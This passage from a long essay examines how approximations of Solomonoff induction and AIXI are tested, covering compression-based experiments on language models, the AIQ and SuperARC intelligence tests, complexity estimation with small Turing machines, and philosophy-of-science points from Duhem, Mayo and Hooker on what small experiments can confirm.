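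In one of the paper's examples, a model with two parameters between 0 and 1 assigns probability $(4 + w_1 + w_2)/16$ to a 1. This probability depends only on the sum of the parameters, so if the true probability is 5/16, $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. For a million observations, the $\lambda \ln n$ term is then about 10 bits instead of 20.

Under the theorem, Solomonoff induction predicts at least as well as the Bayesian learner, apart from a constant that includes the length of the model's description. Like Wan and Mei's inequality, the theorem gives no lower limit on how well the neural model predicts compared with Solomonoff induction. It also applies to a learner that averages over parameters, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

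### Two sequences with the same statistics

Experiments might settle the question if theory doesn't, but Zenil and colleagues argue that compression scores are weak evidence. A compressor can exploit repeated substrings without representing anything like the program that produced them, so a language model that compresses well may have learned only statistical regularities. Zenil and colleagues call for experiments that vary the underlying programs while holding statistical compressibility fixed.

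De Bruijn sequences provide such a pair. These are loops of $2^n$ bits in which every pattern of $n$ bits occurs exactly once. Here are two with $n = 4$:

```
0000100110101111
0000111101100101
```

The first follows a simple rule. After the opening 00001, each bit is 1 exactly when the bits three and four places back differ.

There are only 16 such loops with $n = 4$, so neither can be much more complex than the other. With $n = 15$, there are $2^{16369}$ loops of 32,768 bits. The same kind of rule, using the bits 14 and 15 places back, generates one of them. A Python program for it might take 100 characters, or 800 bits. A loop chosen at random almost certainly has no program shorter than 16,000 bits.

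Context tree weighting with up to 14 bits of memory can't distinguish the two loops. If the last 14 bits of each loop serve as the starting context, the method gives both loops exactly the same total probability, because its estimates depend only on how many 0s and 1s have followed each context, and those counts are the same for every loop in the set. Looking for repeats doesn't help either, because no pattern longer than 14 bits occurs twice, and pointing to an earlier position takes about as many bits as the match would save.

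An experimenter could start both loops at random points and measure a model's accuracy over the first 8,000 bits. On the rule-based loop, Solomonoff induction with Python as the reference machine would make at most about 800 mistakes, an accuracy of at least 90%. On the random loop, no method's expected accuracy could be much above 56%, and reaching even that would require noticing that patterns never recur. Finding the rule is feasible, since the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm can recover a rule of this kind from 30 consecutive bits. A model might pass a single test because it had seen similar rules in training, so a convincing experiment would need many rules with programs of different lengths.

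Zenil and colleagues report no experiments that match sequences in this way. Grau-Moya and colleagues' algorithmic tasks come fairly close. When the task is to reverse a random string, the input has no pattern, and the scoring counts only the output, which the algorithm determines. But nobody matched those tasks for compressibility, and the networks trained on random programs improved only slightly at them.

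### Searching a small class of programs

Zenil and colleagues compared statistical predictors with an explicit search through programs. Their class had 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, and they selected 48 whose first 16 output bits were ambiguous. Each predictor saw those 16 bits and had to predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss per bit | Found the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
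| All matching rules, equal weights | 0.748 | 0.700 | 17% |
| All matching rules, shorter ones weighted more | 0.654 | 1.805 | 10% |
| Small transformer | 0.544 | 6.890 | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 0.538 | 0.814 | 2% |

Context tree weighting had a much lower log loss than the transformer but was no more accurate, which supports the point that a predictor can get a good coding score without having learned the rule. Comparing the transformer with the two searches is lopsided, because the transformer had only the 16 bits to train on, while the searches started with a list that contained the right answer.

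The first two rows are more relevant to Solomonoff induction, because they differ only in the preference for short programs. That preference made the predictions worse, raising the log loss above the 1 bit that comes from guessing 50% every time, so the predictor often gave high probability to wrong answers. This shows that weighting by length can hurt on problems that aren't drawn from the length-weighted prior. It doesn't refute the theory, since a mixture is only guaranteed the lowest average loss on data drawn from its own prior, and these 48 rules were chosen for their ambiguity, with equal numbers from four families.

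### Twenty-six language models

The same paper reports tests of 26 versions of downloadable language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, Zenil and colleagues defined 177,591 simple generators and gave each a description length. For example, repeating one digit forever takes 3.58 bits, while a rule based on the previous two digits takes 20.43 bits and so gets about 1/117,000 as much weight.

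The main test used the regret bound for mixtures to compare language models with the counting estimate from context tree weighting, extended to three symbols and used without memory. If a mixture gives this estimate a weight of 0.10, its total log loss can never exceed the estimate's by more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every language model exceeded this bound on its worst sequence. The gap between the model's loss and the estimate's was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

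These are poor results for the median model. A predictor that always gave each digit a probability of one third would trail the counting estimate by at most 32.4 bits over 24 digits. But the 3.32-bit limit comes from the chosen weight of 0.10, whereas in Solomonoff induction the rival's weight depends on the length of its program. If that program took 20 characters of Python, or 160 bits, even the worst model's result would fall within the bound. The test therefore rules out one particular mixture. Zenil and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that a model could still satisfy the bound with a larger constant.

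Longer sequences are more informative because a mixture's regret has to stop growing. Zenil and colleagues extended the test to 256 digits for six models. Three levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind the rival, as a mixture would if it gave the rival a smaller weight. The other three kept falling further behind, which is evidence against their behaving like a mixture, although 256 digits are too few to show that they would never level off.

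A small network trained on samples from the 177,591 generators did worse than most of the language models. It trailed the counting estimate by 112 bits, and the gap was still growing by about 5 bits per digit. All the generators are deterministic, so training never penalized the network for being too certain about a random sequence. Li and Teng's analysis does not rule out this kind of failure on a source with little or no weight in training.

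Zenil and colleagues also tested whether larger models' losses more closely follow the pattern expected from a length-weighted mixture. They used a scale on which 0 matches the mixture and 1 matches the counting estimate. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, but in the Gemma 4 family it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. When the researchers put a space after each digit, one Gemma model's score changed from 2.47 to −1.74, and most of the Qwen trend disappeared.

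## Intelligence tests that estimate uncomputable quantities

Zenil and colleagues could compute the losses they compared, but some intelligence tests try to estimate a score that no program can compute. Their designers have to approximate the score as well as the method being tested, so a surprising result can come from either the agent or the test.

### Reward over all environments

The best-known score of this kind is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which they published in 2007. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it grew out of a survey of some 70 informal definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter condensed these into one, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and wrote it as a formula for an agent $\pi$:

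$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds a fixed limit, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. One environment with a 10-bit program has the same weight as 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. A perfect chess player that can do nothing else scores close to zero, because chess is only one environment and its rules require a fairly long program.

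No program can compute this score. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the sum has infinitely many terms, and each interaction can go on forever. There is also no general way to tell whether an environment's program keeps its rewards within the limit or will ever produce its next output.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They sampled random programs $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, let the agent interact with each one, and averaged the rewards:

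$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ has disappeared because random sampling already favors short programs. The test therefore never has to calculate the complexity of an environment.

The programs were written in BF, the tiny language from which BrainPhoque derives, with an added instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, a program reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes a reward and an observation. For example, the program `,..` reads one action and writes it twice, once as the reward and once as the observation. With five symbols and evenly spaced rewards, the agent's five actions earn −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action will soon find the best one, but it would do badly in an environment where the best action depends on the latest observation.

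Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and about 90% stayed within this limit. They also discarded programs that never read or never wrote anything. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Nearly 40% of the accepted programs had ten symbols or fewer, so the score depends heavily on very simple environments.

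They tested six agents:

- Random, which picks actions at random
- Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ), three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is after each observation
- MC-AIXI, the AIXI-like agent from 2011.

After 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked in this order, with MC-AIXI on top. Legg and Veness had expected that order and treat it as a sign that the test works, but it is a fairly weak one. MC-AIXI did not rank first in shorter runs, which they attributed to its complex model learning slowly. That is plausible, but it means they could have accepted either result as consistent with a working test. They concede that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct.

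### Repeating the AIQ experiments

Legg and Veness plotted their scores but gave few details of the agents' settings. Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives the difference between each agent's best new score and the original one, on the scale from −100 to 100:

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
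|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents ranked in the same order as before, and the simpler agents' scores were very close to the original ones. All four scored about one point lower after 100,000 cycles, perhaps because the new sample of programs was slightly harder. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, but nobody knows which settings Legg and Veness used for it.

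Those settings strongly affect the score. Vadinský tried 840 combinations for MC-AIXI, and they averaged 47.5 points after 100,000 cycles. Combinations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and the rest averaged 49.5. The weakest group the analysis identified averaged 26.8 and the strongest 51.9, a gap of about 25 points. A careless choice of settings could therefore lower MC-AIXI's score by far more than the reproduction's largest discrepancy, so an AIQ score is not a property of the algorithm alone.

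The strongest group used trees that looked back 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. Legg and Veness had also found that the score seemed to level off at a depth of 8. Either the sampled environments rarely reward a longer memory, or 100,000 cycles are too few for the agent to learn to use one.

### How far the ranking depends on the language

The bad-prior results show that a strange reference machine can make AIXI itself score close to the minimum. Legg and Veness hoped that a simple, natural machine would avoid such problems. They varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. They report that none of these changes affected the results in any important way.

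The reproduction only partly confirmed the original findings. Changing the number of observation cells made no significant difference overall, although it affected MC-AIXI somewhat. Changing the number of symbols, which also changes the number of available actions, altered the ranking. Every agent except Freq scored lower with more symbols, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings were too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. Retuning them might then restore the original ranking, but the result still shows that a ranking from one version of the test may not hold for another.

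All these versions use BF. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists. One resembling the logic language Prolog would favor environments with logical rules. They tried neither and describe their result as a single data point.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but may not be complex enough, since the differences between agents are small. Later results fit this conclusion. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two agents that learn with neural networks. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, a method from 1989. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in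 the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applied the test to a neural version of Q-learning.

### Estimating the complexity of a short string

AIQ avoids calculating complexity, but a designer who wants to grade problems by difficulty needs a complexity value for each one. Finding it by exhaustive search takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness mention an earlier test, the C-test, which had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. They also mention a test that applied the compression program gzip to a description of each environment, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning.

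gzip belongs to the Lempel-Ziv family of compressors. One version cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest piece that hasn't already been a phrase. It cuts 001 into 0 and 01, for example. Fewer phrases mean a simpler string.

Hector Zenil and others developed an alternative, the Coding Theorem Method. It runs a large number of small Turing machines and counts how often each string comes out. A string that many machines print should be simple, because the coding theorem says that

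$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1)$$

where $m(x)$ is the total weight of the programs that print exactly $x$ and halt, and $O(1)$ is an error that stays below some constant for all strings. The method puts the measured frequency in place of $m(x)$.

We can work through a very small case by hand. Consider Turing machines with two states and two symbols. For each combination of state and symbol, a machine either writes a symbol and halts (two options), or writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters one of the two states (eight options). There are four combinations of state and symbol, so there are $10^4$ machines. If we start each one on a tape of 0s and again on a tape of 1s, 6,088 of the 20,000 runs halt, all within six steps. Counting the visited cells as the output, only 40 runs print a three-bit string:

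| Strings | Runs that print each | Estimated complexity | Lempel-Ziv phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 4 | 10.6 bits | 2 |
| 001, 110 | 6 | 10.0 bits | 2 |
| 010, 101 | 4 | 10.6 bits | 3 |
| 011, 100 | 6 | 10.0 bits | 3 |

The two methods rank the strings differently. By machine frequency, 001 is simpler than 000, while Lempel-Ziv gives them the same complexity. Lempel-Ziv also rates 100 as more complex than its reversal, 001. Machine frequency gives estimates of 10 bits for a three-bit string, so these estimates are useful only for comparing strings, not as program lengths.

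Larger machines can print longer strings and may give a more sensible ranking of them. But the number of machines grows quickly, from about 7.5 million with three states to 11 billion with four and 27 trillion with five. An experimenter also has to know when to give up on a machine that is still running. Mathematicians have found the greatest number of steps a machine of these small sizes can take before halting, but no program can compute this limit for every size.

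### The dispute over small machines

Paul Vitányi's *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020) criticized this way of estimating Kolmogorov complexity, and Zenil published a reply the same year. One difficulty is that the coding theorem allows an error of up to some unknown constant, and even a few bits would be enough to reorder every string in the table. The theorem also concerns a universal machine, but no machine with two states and two symbols is universal.

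Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the reference machine, but say that different machines have generally given convergent values, so the choice may matter little as long as the machine is "natural". Agreement among several classes of small machines would be real evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one class alone, but it would not show that the ranking matches the one from Python or any other large programming language. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine either.

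Strings longer than a dozen or so bits need a further step. The Block Decomposition Method cuts a string into blocks, looks up each block's estimate in a table, and combines them:

$$\text{BDM}(x) = \sum_i \big(\text{CTM}(x_i) + \log_2 m_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the different blocks $x_i$, $\text{CTM}(x_i)$ is the estimate from small machines, and $m_i$ is the number of times that block occurs. With three-bit blocks and the values above, a string of 24 zeros gets $10.6 + \log_2 8$, or about 13.6 bits.

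Writing the numbers from 0 to 7 in binary, one after another, gives 000001010011100101110111. All eight blocks are different, so the estimate is about 82 bits, and it stays the same if we shuffle the blocks. This hardly matters for such short strings, but it does for longer ones. Writing out all the 12-bit numbers in order gives 49,152 bits that a very short program can print. A random shuffle of the same blocks almost certainly has no program much shorter than 43,000 bits. With separate 12-bit blocks, the method gives both strings the same value.

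In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim, Zenil and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the method can miss patterns that cross block boundaries. They argue that it is still better than ordinary compression, which detects only statistical regularities, and give the digits of π as an example of a string with a rule but no statistical pattern. But they also say that over long ranges the method behaves like entropy, a purely statistical measure. A long stretch of π would therefore score as random under this method too. The method's advantage is greatest on short strings, where the constant in the coding theorem matters most.

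### SuperARC's tasks and scores

SuperARC, published in *Nature Communications*, uses these estimates to test current AI models. Its designers wanted a test that doesn't depend on human knowledge and can generate new problems indefinitely, so developers can't train on leaked answers. They reason that a system understands a sequence if it can find a short program that reproduces the sequence and predicts how it continues.

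In one experiment, three forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary strings. On "climbers", strings estimated to be unusually simple for their length, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while Chronos and TimeGPT-1 barely reached 50%. On random strings, where no predictor can be expected to beat guessing, all three did about as well as guessing. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to reproduce sequences of numbers. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

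The main ranking comes from 100 short binary sequences. Each language model had to give a formula that reproduced the sequence, and the score was

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the share of correct answers that are real formulas, $\rho_2$ the share that merely list the positions of the 1s, and $\rho_3$ the share that copy the sequence. Wrong answers score nothing. Each $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rewards compression, based on the block estimate for the sequence divided by the one for the answer. A copy has a ratio of about 1 and gets $\tanh(1)$, or 0.762, so a model that copies every sequence scores 0.008.

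| Model | Real formulas | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and the block method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-Mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude-4.5, Gemini-3-Pro, Grok-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

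Fifteen of the 28 language models in the ranking, including the newest, got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that new versions often get worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. They also conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and can progress further only if combined with symbolic methods, which build and check explicit programs or rules.

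### What the SuperARC ranking measures

At least for AIXI, the perfect score in the top row can't have been measured, because no computer can run AIXI. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that the block method "would achieve" perfect scores and excels "by design". The same method supplies the complexity estimates in the scoring formula. The comparison is therefore not independent evidence that the method is more intelligent than a language model, just as AIXI's top place on Legg and Hutter's measure is not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence.

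The paper sorts its binary strings into climbers and random ones, and its scoring of the random ones also conflicts with the theory. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so copying such a string is about the best any method can do, yet a copy scores less than a hundredth of full marks. A score that rounds to 1.000 would require real formulas whose estimated complexity, after adjusting for length, is less than a quarter of the sequence's, which no method could achieve on random strings. The paper's statement that algorithmic information theory can accurately predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity" can't be right, since nothing predicts fair coin tosses better than chance.

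The zeros are difficult to interpret. DeepSeek earned its 0.007 by copying all 100 sequences, so a one-line program that repeats its input would outscore ChatGPT-5.2. The newer models may have tried and failed to find real formulas, while older ones gave safer answers. They may also have misunderstood the task, because the researchers deliberately used the simplest possible prompt. The scores alone don't show whether the newer models are less capable or respond differently to a vague request. Testing a second prompt that explained the scoring would help to separate these possibilities.

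Models did much better when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memorization and kept only binary sequences in the main ranking. Memorization is a reasonable concern, since lists such as the primes appear all over the internet. But whole-number sequences are also more likely to have a formula worth finding, and excluding them removed the problems on which the models could show some skill.

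The researchers say that the models fail mostly on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate, and over such a wide range of complexity that small errors in the estimates wouldn't matter. The scores also stayed stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 sequences. These are good answers to the worry about noisy estimates, but they don't address the effect of the prompt or the researchers' choice of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 as weights.

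The SuperARC results also predate the Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra models. *From AGI to ASI* lists several recent results from AI systems, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. These are hard to reconcile with the SuperARC paper's claim that language models only retrieve or produce models of sequences they saw in training, if that claim extends to newer systems. Zenil and colleagues say the claim doesn't extend to Fable and Astra, because they combine language models with symbolic methods. But Zenil and colleagues also count any neural network that builds and tests explicit models as performing "symbolic model synthesis", even if it has no separate symbolic part. Under that definition, a language model that learned to do well on SuperARC by itself would count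 as a success for symbolic methods, so no SuperARC score could refute the claim that progress requires them.

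## What a small experiment can confirm or refute

If every possible SuperARC score fits a claim about symbolic methods, no score can be evidence for or against it. Most experiments on Solomonoff induction and AIXI don't have this problem, but it is still hard to say what their results are evidence about. A theory of ideal reasoning doesn't by itself imply that a particular program will do well on a 4×4 grid. That prediction also requires assuming that the class of hypotheses contains a good model of the grid, that the search looks far enough ahead, that the agent explores enough, and that the code has no serious bugs.

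If the agent then fails, the failure shows only that the theory or at least one of these auxiliary assumptions is false. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Four independent assumptions that are each 80% likely have only a 41% chance of all being true, so even an experimenter who is fairly confident in each should expect at least one to be wrong. Success is ambiguous too, because a program can score well for reasons unrelated to the theory.

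### The problem in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The theory here is a claim that an experiment could provide evidence for or against, such as "weighing hypotheses by program length is a good way to learn tasks like these", rather than a theorem, which no experiment can refute. An approximation is faithful if it behaves enough like the ideal on the test's tasks for the ideal's merits to affect the score. Suppose a good score has probability 0.9 if the theory is right and the approximation is faithful, and 0.4 otherwise, since mediocre methods sometimes do well on easy tasks.

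Someone starts with a 50% belief in the theory and, independently, gives even odds that the approximation is faithful. If the theory is right, the probability of a good score is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

and if the theory is wrong it is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a good score is

$$\frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.40} \approx 0.62$$

and after a bad score it is $0.35/(0.35 + 0.60)$, or about 0.37. Other beliefs about the approximation give these results:

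| Probability that the approximation is faithful | Belief in the theory after a good score | Belief in the theory after a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 48% |
| 50% | 62% | 37% |
| 90% | 68% | 20% |
| 100% | 69% | 14% |

If the approximation is doubtful, neither a success nor a failure changes belief in the theory much. Confidence in the approximation matters more when the test fails. Raising that confidence from even odds to certainty adds 7 points to belief in the theory after a success, but subtracts 23 after a failure. Someone who hopes to refute a theory with a small experiment therefore has more reason to check the approximation than someone who hopes to confirm it.

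Repeating a failed test with the same approximation doesn't get around this. After a long series of failures, we can practically rule out that the theory is right and the approximation is faithful, which leaves three other combinations. If both odds were even at the start, these three are equally likely, and the theory is right in one of them. Our belief in the theory therefore stays above one third however many times the agent fails. If the approximation had only a 10% chance of being faithful, our belief stays above 47%.

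People with different starting beliefs will also blame a failed experiment on different things. Someone who is 90% sure of the theory and 50% sure of the approximation should, after one failure, still be 84% sure of the theory but only 20% sure of the approximation. Someone who starts only 10% sure of the theory and 50% sure of the approximation should drop to 6% and 48%. Both are reasoning correctly. This may be partly why so few experiments in this field have changed anyone's mind about the theories.

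The probability of a good score when the theory is wrong matters at least as much. It can be high, as the tasks on which MC-AIXI did about as well without its full planner show. If a wrong theory would succeed 85% of the time, then with even odds that the approximation is faithful, a success leaves belief in the theory at 51%, practically unchanged. If a wrong theory would succeed only 5% of the time, a success raises that belief to 90%. Making the task harder can therefore strengthen a confirmation more than perfecting the approximation.

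All these probabilities are made up, and real researchers would have trouble agreeing on any of them. The calculation also treats "faithful" as a yes-or-no matter. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. It suggests that researchers can improve an experiment by checking the approximation separately and by choosing tasks that a wrong theory would fail.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her theory of evidence on demanding tests of this kind. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, it must have been very likely to do worse on the test. In the example above, a wrong theory has only a 60% chance of a bad score, so a good score gives the theory little support.

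Mayo would reject the rest of the calculation, because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim and doesn't give the claim a probability. This is an advantage here, since nobody knows how to assign a sensible prior probability to "AIXI is the right basis for general intelligence". We can often find out how frequently a method without the theory's special features would pass the test by running such a method and counting its passes.

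Mayo also warns against treating a win over one rival as strong evidence. Suppose the hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the only rival is that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the rival, so the comparison favors the hypothesis as strongly as possible. But one white swan hardly tests the hypothesis, since the true figure might be 30%. Experiments on induction often make this kind of comparison. Bennett's arithmetic trials, for example, compared choosing the weakest hypothesis only with choosing the shortest, and another rule might have beaten both.

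Even a well-established effect doesn't establish a theory that would explain it. In a blog post, *Response to Ben Recht's post ("What is Statistics' Purpose?")* (2024), Mayo explains that ruling out chance gives evidence of the kind of discrepancy the test was designed to detect, but doesn't severely test a further claim just because it would explain that discrepancy. For example, a researcher could show beyond doubt that networks trained on random programs predict better than untrained ones. Solomonoff's theory would explain this, but so would the more modest idea that practice on varied patterns helps.

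*Severe Testing* is largely an argument with van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend tests based on the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On their view, the strength of the evidence depends only on that ratio. This attractive principle implies that two people with identical data have identical evidence, even if one of them had planned to stop early if the results looked good. Mayo replies that a researcher who is free to pick the hypothesis after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits, even if it is false. As the statistician George Barnard remarked, there is always the rival hypothesis that things just had to turn out the way they did.

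Support for Solomonoff induction is especially easy to find, because an author who picks the reference machine after the experiment can make any successful program count as an approximation. Mayo calls a procedure that was practically guaranteed to find agreement "bad evidence, no test".

Choosing among many runs has a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter tries ten settings of an agent, each with a 40% chance of a good score even if the theory is wrong, and publishes the best one. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one is good is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, so the published success was almost certain whether or not the theory is right. A careful Bayesian who knew about the ten attempts would also discount it, so the two schools disagree less on this point than their papers suggest. Publishing all ten scores would let readers of either school judge the evidence themselves.

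### Checking the approximation separately

In a LessWrong discussion under the post *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, someone asked how anyone could know that an approximation is good. Some changes to a method create massive errors, while others create small errors that don't spread, so the questioner wanted an argument that a given approximation is of the second kind. Someone replied that the field is challenging, but that the short answer is probably "by using stochastic testing", which means trying the approximation on random samples. The reply also cited theorems showing that, under fairly weak conditions, computable distributions can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, depending on how one measures closeness.

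A theorem that good approximations exist doesn't show that a particular implementation is one of them. Random testing measures average performance, and under Li and Teng's bound, a predictor with a tiny average gap can still do terribly on particular sources. It is also unclear what to compare the random samples with, because nobody can compute the ideal predictor's predictions.

Errors can spread more easily in planning than in prediction. A predictor receives the true next symbol after each guess, so a poor estimate at one step needn't affect the next. A planner simulates each step from the one before, so a mistake can carry forward. If a model gets 99% of single steps right, about 18% of its simulated 20-step futures contain a mistake. An approximation accurate enough for prediction with Solomonoff induction may therefore be too inaccurate for planning with AIXI.

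The best available check is to use a class of hypotheses small enough for a program to compute the exact Bayesian answer, then measure how far the approximation is from that answer instead of how well it scores. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with context trees. With the earlier numbers, if such a check raised the probability that the approximation is faithful from 50% to 90%, a later failure would lower belief in the theory to 20% instead of 37%. But the check covers only the conditions it was run under, including sequence length, and there is no exact answer to check against for the mixture over all programs.

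An experimenter can also test whether limited resources caused a failure by increasing them. Suppose an agent runs with five different numbers of simulations per move, and each increase raises the score. If simulations made no difference, the chance of getting the scores in that order would be 1 in 120. The search was then probably a bottleneck, so an earlier failure with few simulations was weak evidence against the theory. If the score stays flat as the experimenter increases simulations, memory and training data one at a time, a shortage of any one of them becomes a less likely explanation for the failure.

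A flat line doesn't prove that the approximation has converged, since a slow program may later finish and change the predictions. A rising line may rise too slowly to matter. According to *From AGI to ASI*, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess. Progress there came from searching more efficiently, with better priors, heuristics and shortcuts such as learned estimates of how good a position is. A trend measured on a toy problem, where brute force still works, could easily be misleading about larger problems.

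### Changing one part at a time

The advice to vary one thing at a time is old, but researchers who test algorithms often ignore it. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that most optimization experiments resembled track meets, in which a researcher races a new algorithm against established ones on standard problems and publishes if it wins. Such a race shows which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in many ways at once.

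Hooker's work on the satisfiability problem illustrates his alternative. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every formula on a list true. A common algorithm sets one variable to true, simplifies the formulas, and continues until it finds a solution. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries false. A "branching rule" determines which variable to set next, and good rules make the search much shorter. Hooker and a colleague considered two explanations for this. Good rules might choose the subproblems most likely to have a solution, or the ones that simplify the formulas most. The researchers modeled each explanation mathematically to predict which rules would do best, then ran plain programs that were identical except for the rule. The results clearly refuted the first explanation and fitted the second.

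So a small experiment can refute a theory. It worked here because the computer ran almost exactly what the theory described, and because the models made definite predictions about particular rules. Hooker points out that the study contributed nothing by the usual standards, since its programs were slower than others in the literature.

Hooker also recommends measuring what the model predicts "and nothing more". Both explanations concerned the size of the search, so the right measurement was the number of search steps rather than running time, which also depends on the machine and the programmer's skill. For approximations of Solomonoff induction, the matching measurement is log loss or squared error, because the theorems bound those quantities. Reward in a game also depends on the planner and on how the agent explores, so an experiment that reports only reward doesn't separate prediction,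 the part of AIXI with strong guarantees, from the parts without them.

The most useful missing experiment of this kind would change only the agent's prior. This would be easy in MC-AIXI, because replacing the two weights of 1/2 in the context tree weighting formula with 0.1 and 0.9 would shift the prior towards larger trees without slowing the calculation. A full design would combine, say, three priors with two planners, two ways of exploring and three memory lengths, for 36 versions of the agent. Hooker recommends this approach, called a factorial design, because it also reveals interactions, such as a prior that helps only when memory is long. With 50 runs of each version, at the 2011 speed of 0.3 seconds per move and 25,000 moves per run, the 4×4 grid problem would take about 3,750 hours of computing, or a few days on a modest cluster. If the preference for small trees made no difference,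 that would be evidence against it as an explanation of the agent's success.

Races also favor established methods, which have had years of tuning. Hooker quotes a suggestion that interior point methods, a family of algorithms for linear programming, might have looked too unpromising to pursue if they had appeared a couple of years later, after the rival simplex programs had improved. Engineers have put far more work into transformers than anyone has put into searching through programs, so if a simple program search loses to a transformer today, the difference in engineering effort may be the reason.

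### Choosing the tasks

Benchmarks can be biased even when everyone is honest. Hooker describes how problems first enter the literature in papers about algorithms that solve them, so problems that existing algorithms handle well are more likely to become benchmarks. Once a set of problems becomes standard, new algorithms with different strengths perform poorly on it and don't get published. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites Hooker's thirty-year-old paper and applies validity theory, which comes from psychological testing and concerns whether a test measures what people take it to measure, to machine learning benchmarks.

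Agents are especially likely to score well for the wrong reasons on this field's toy tasks, because the person who builds the agent usually also chooses the tasks and the class of hypotheses. For example, a grid with one dispenser suits an agent whose hypotheses are the possible locations of a dispenser. This would be less likely if someone else chose the tasks after the agent was finished.

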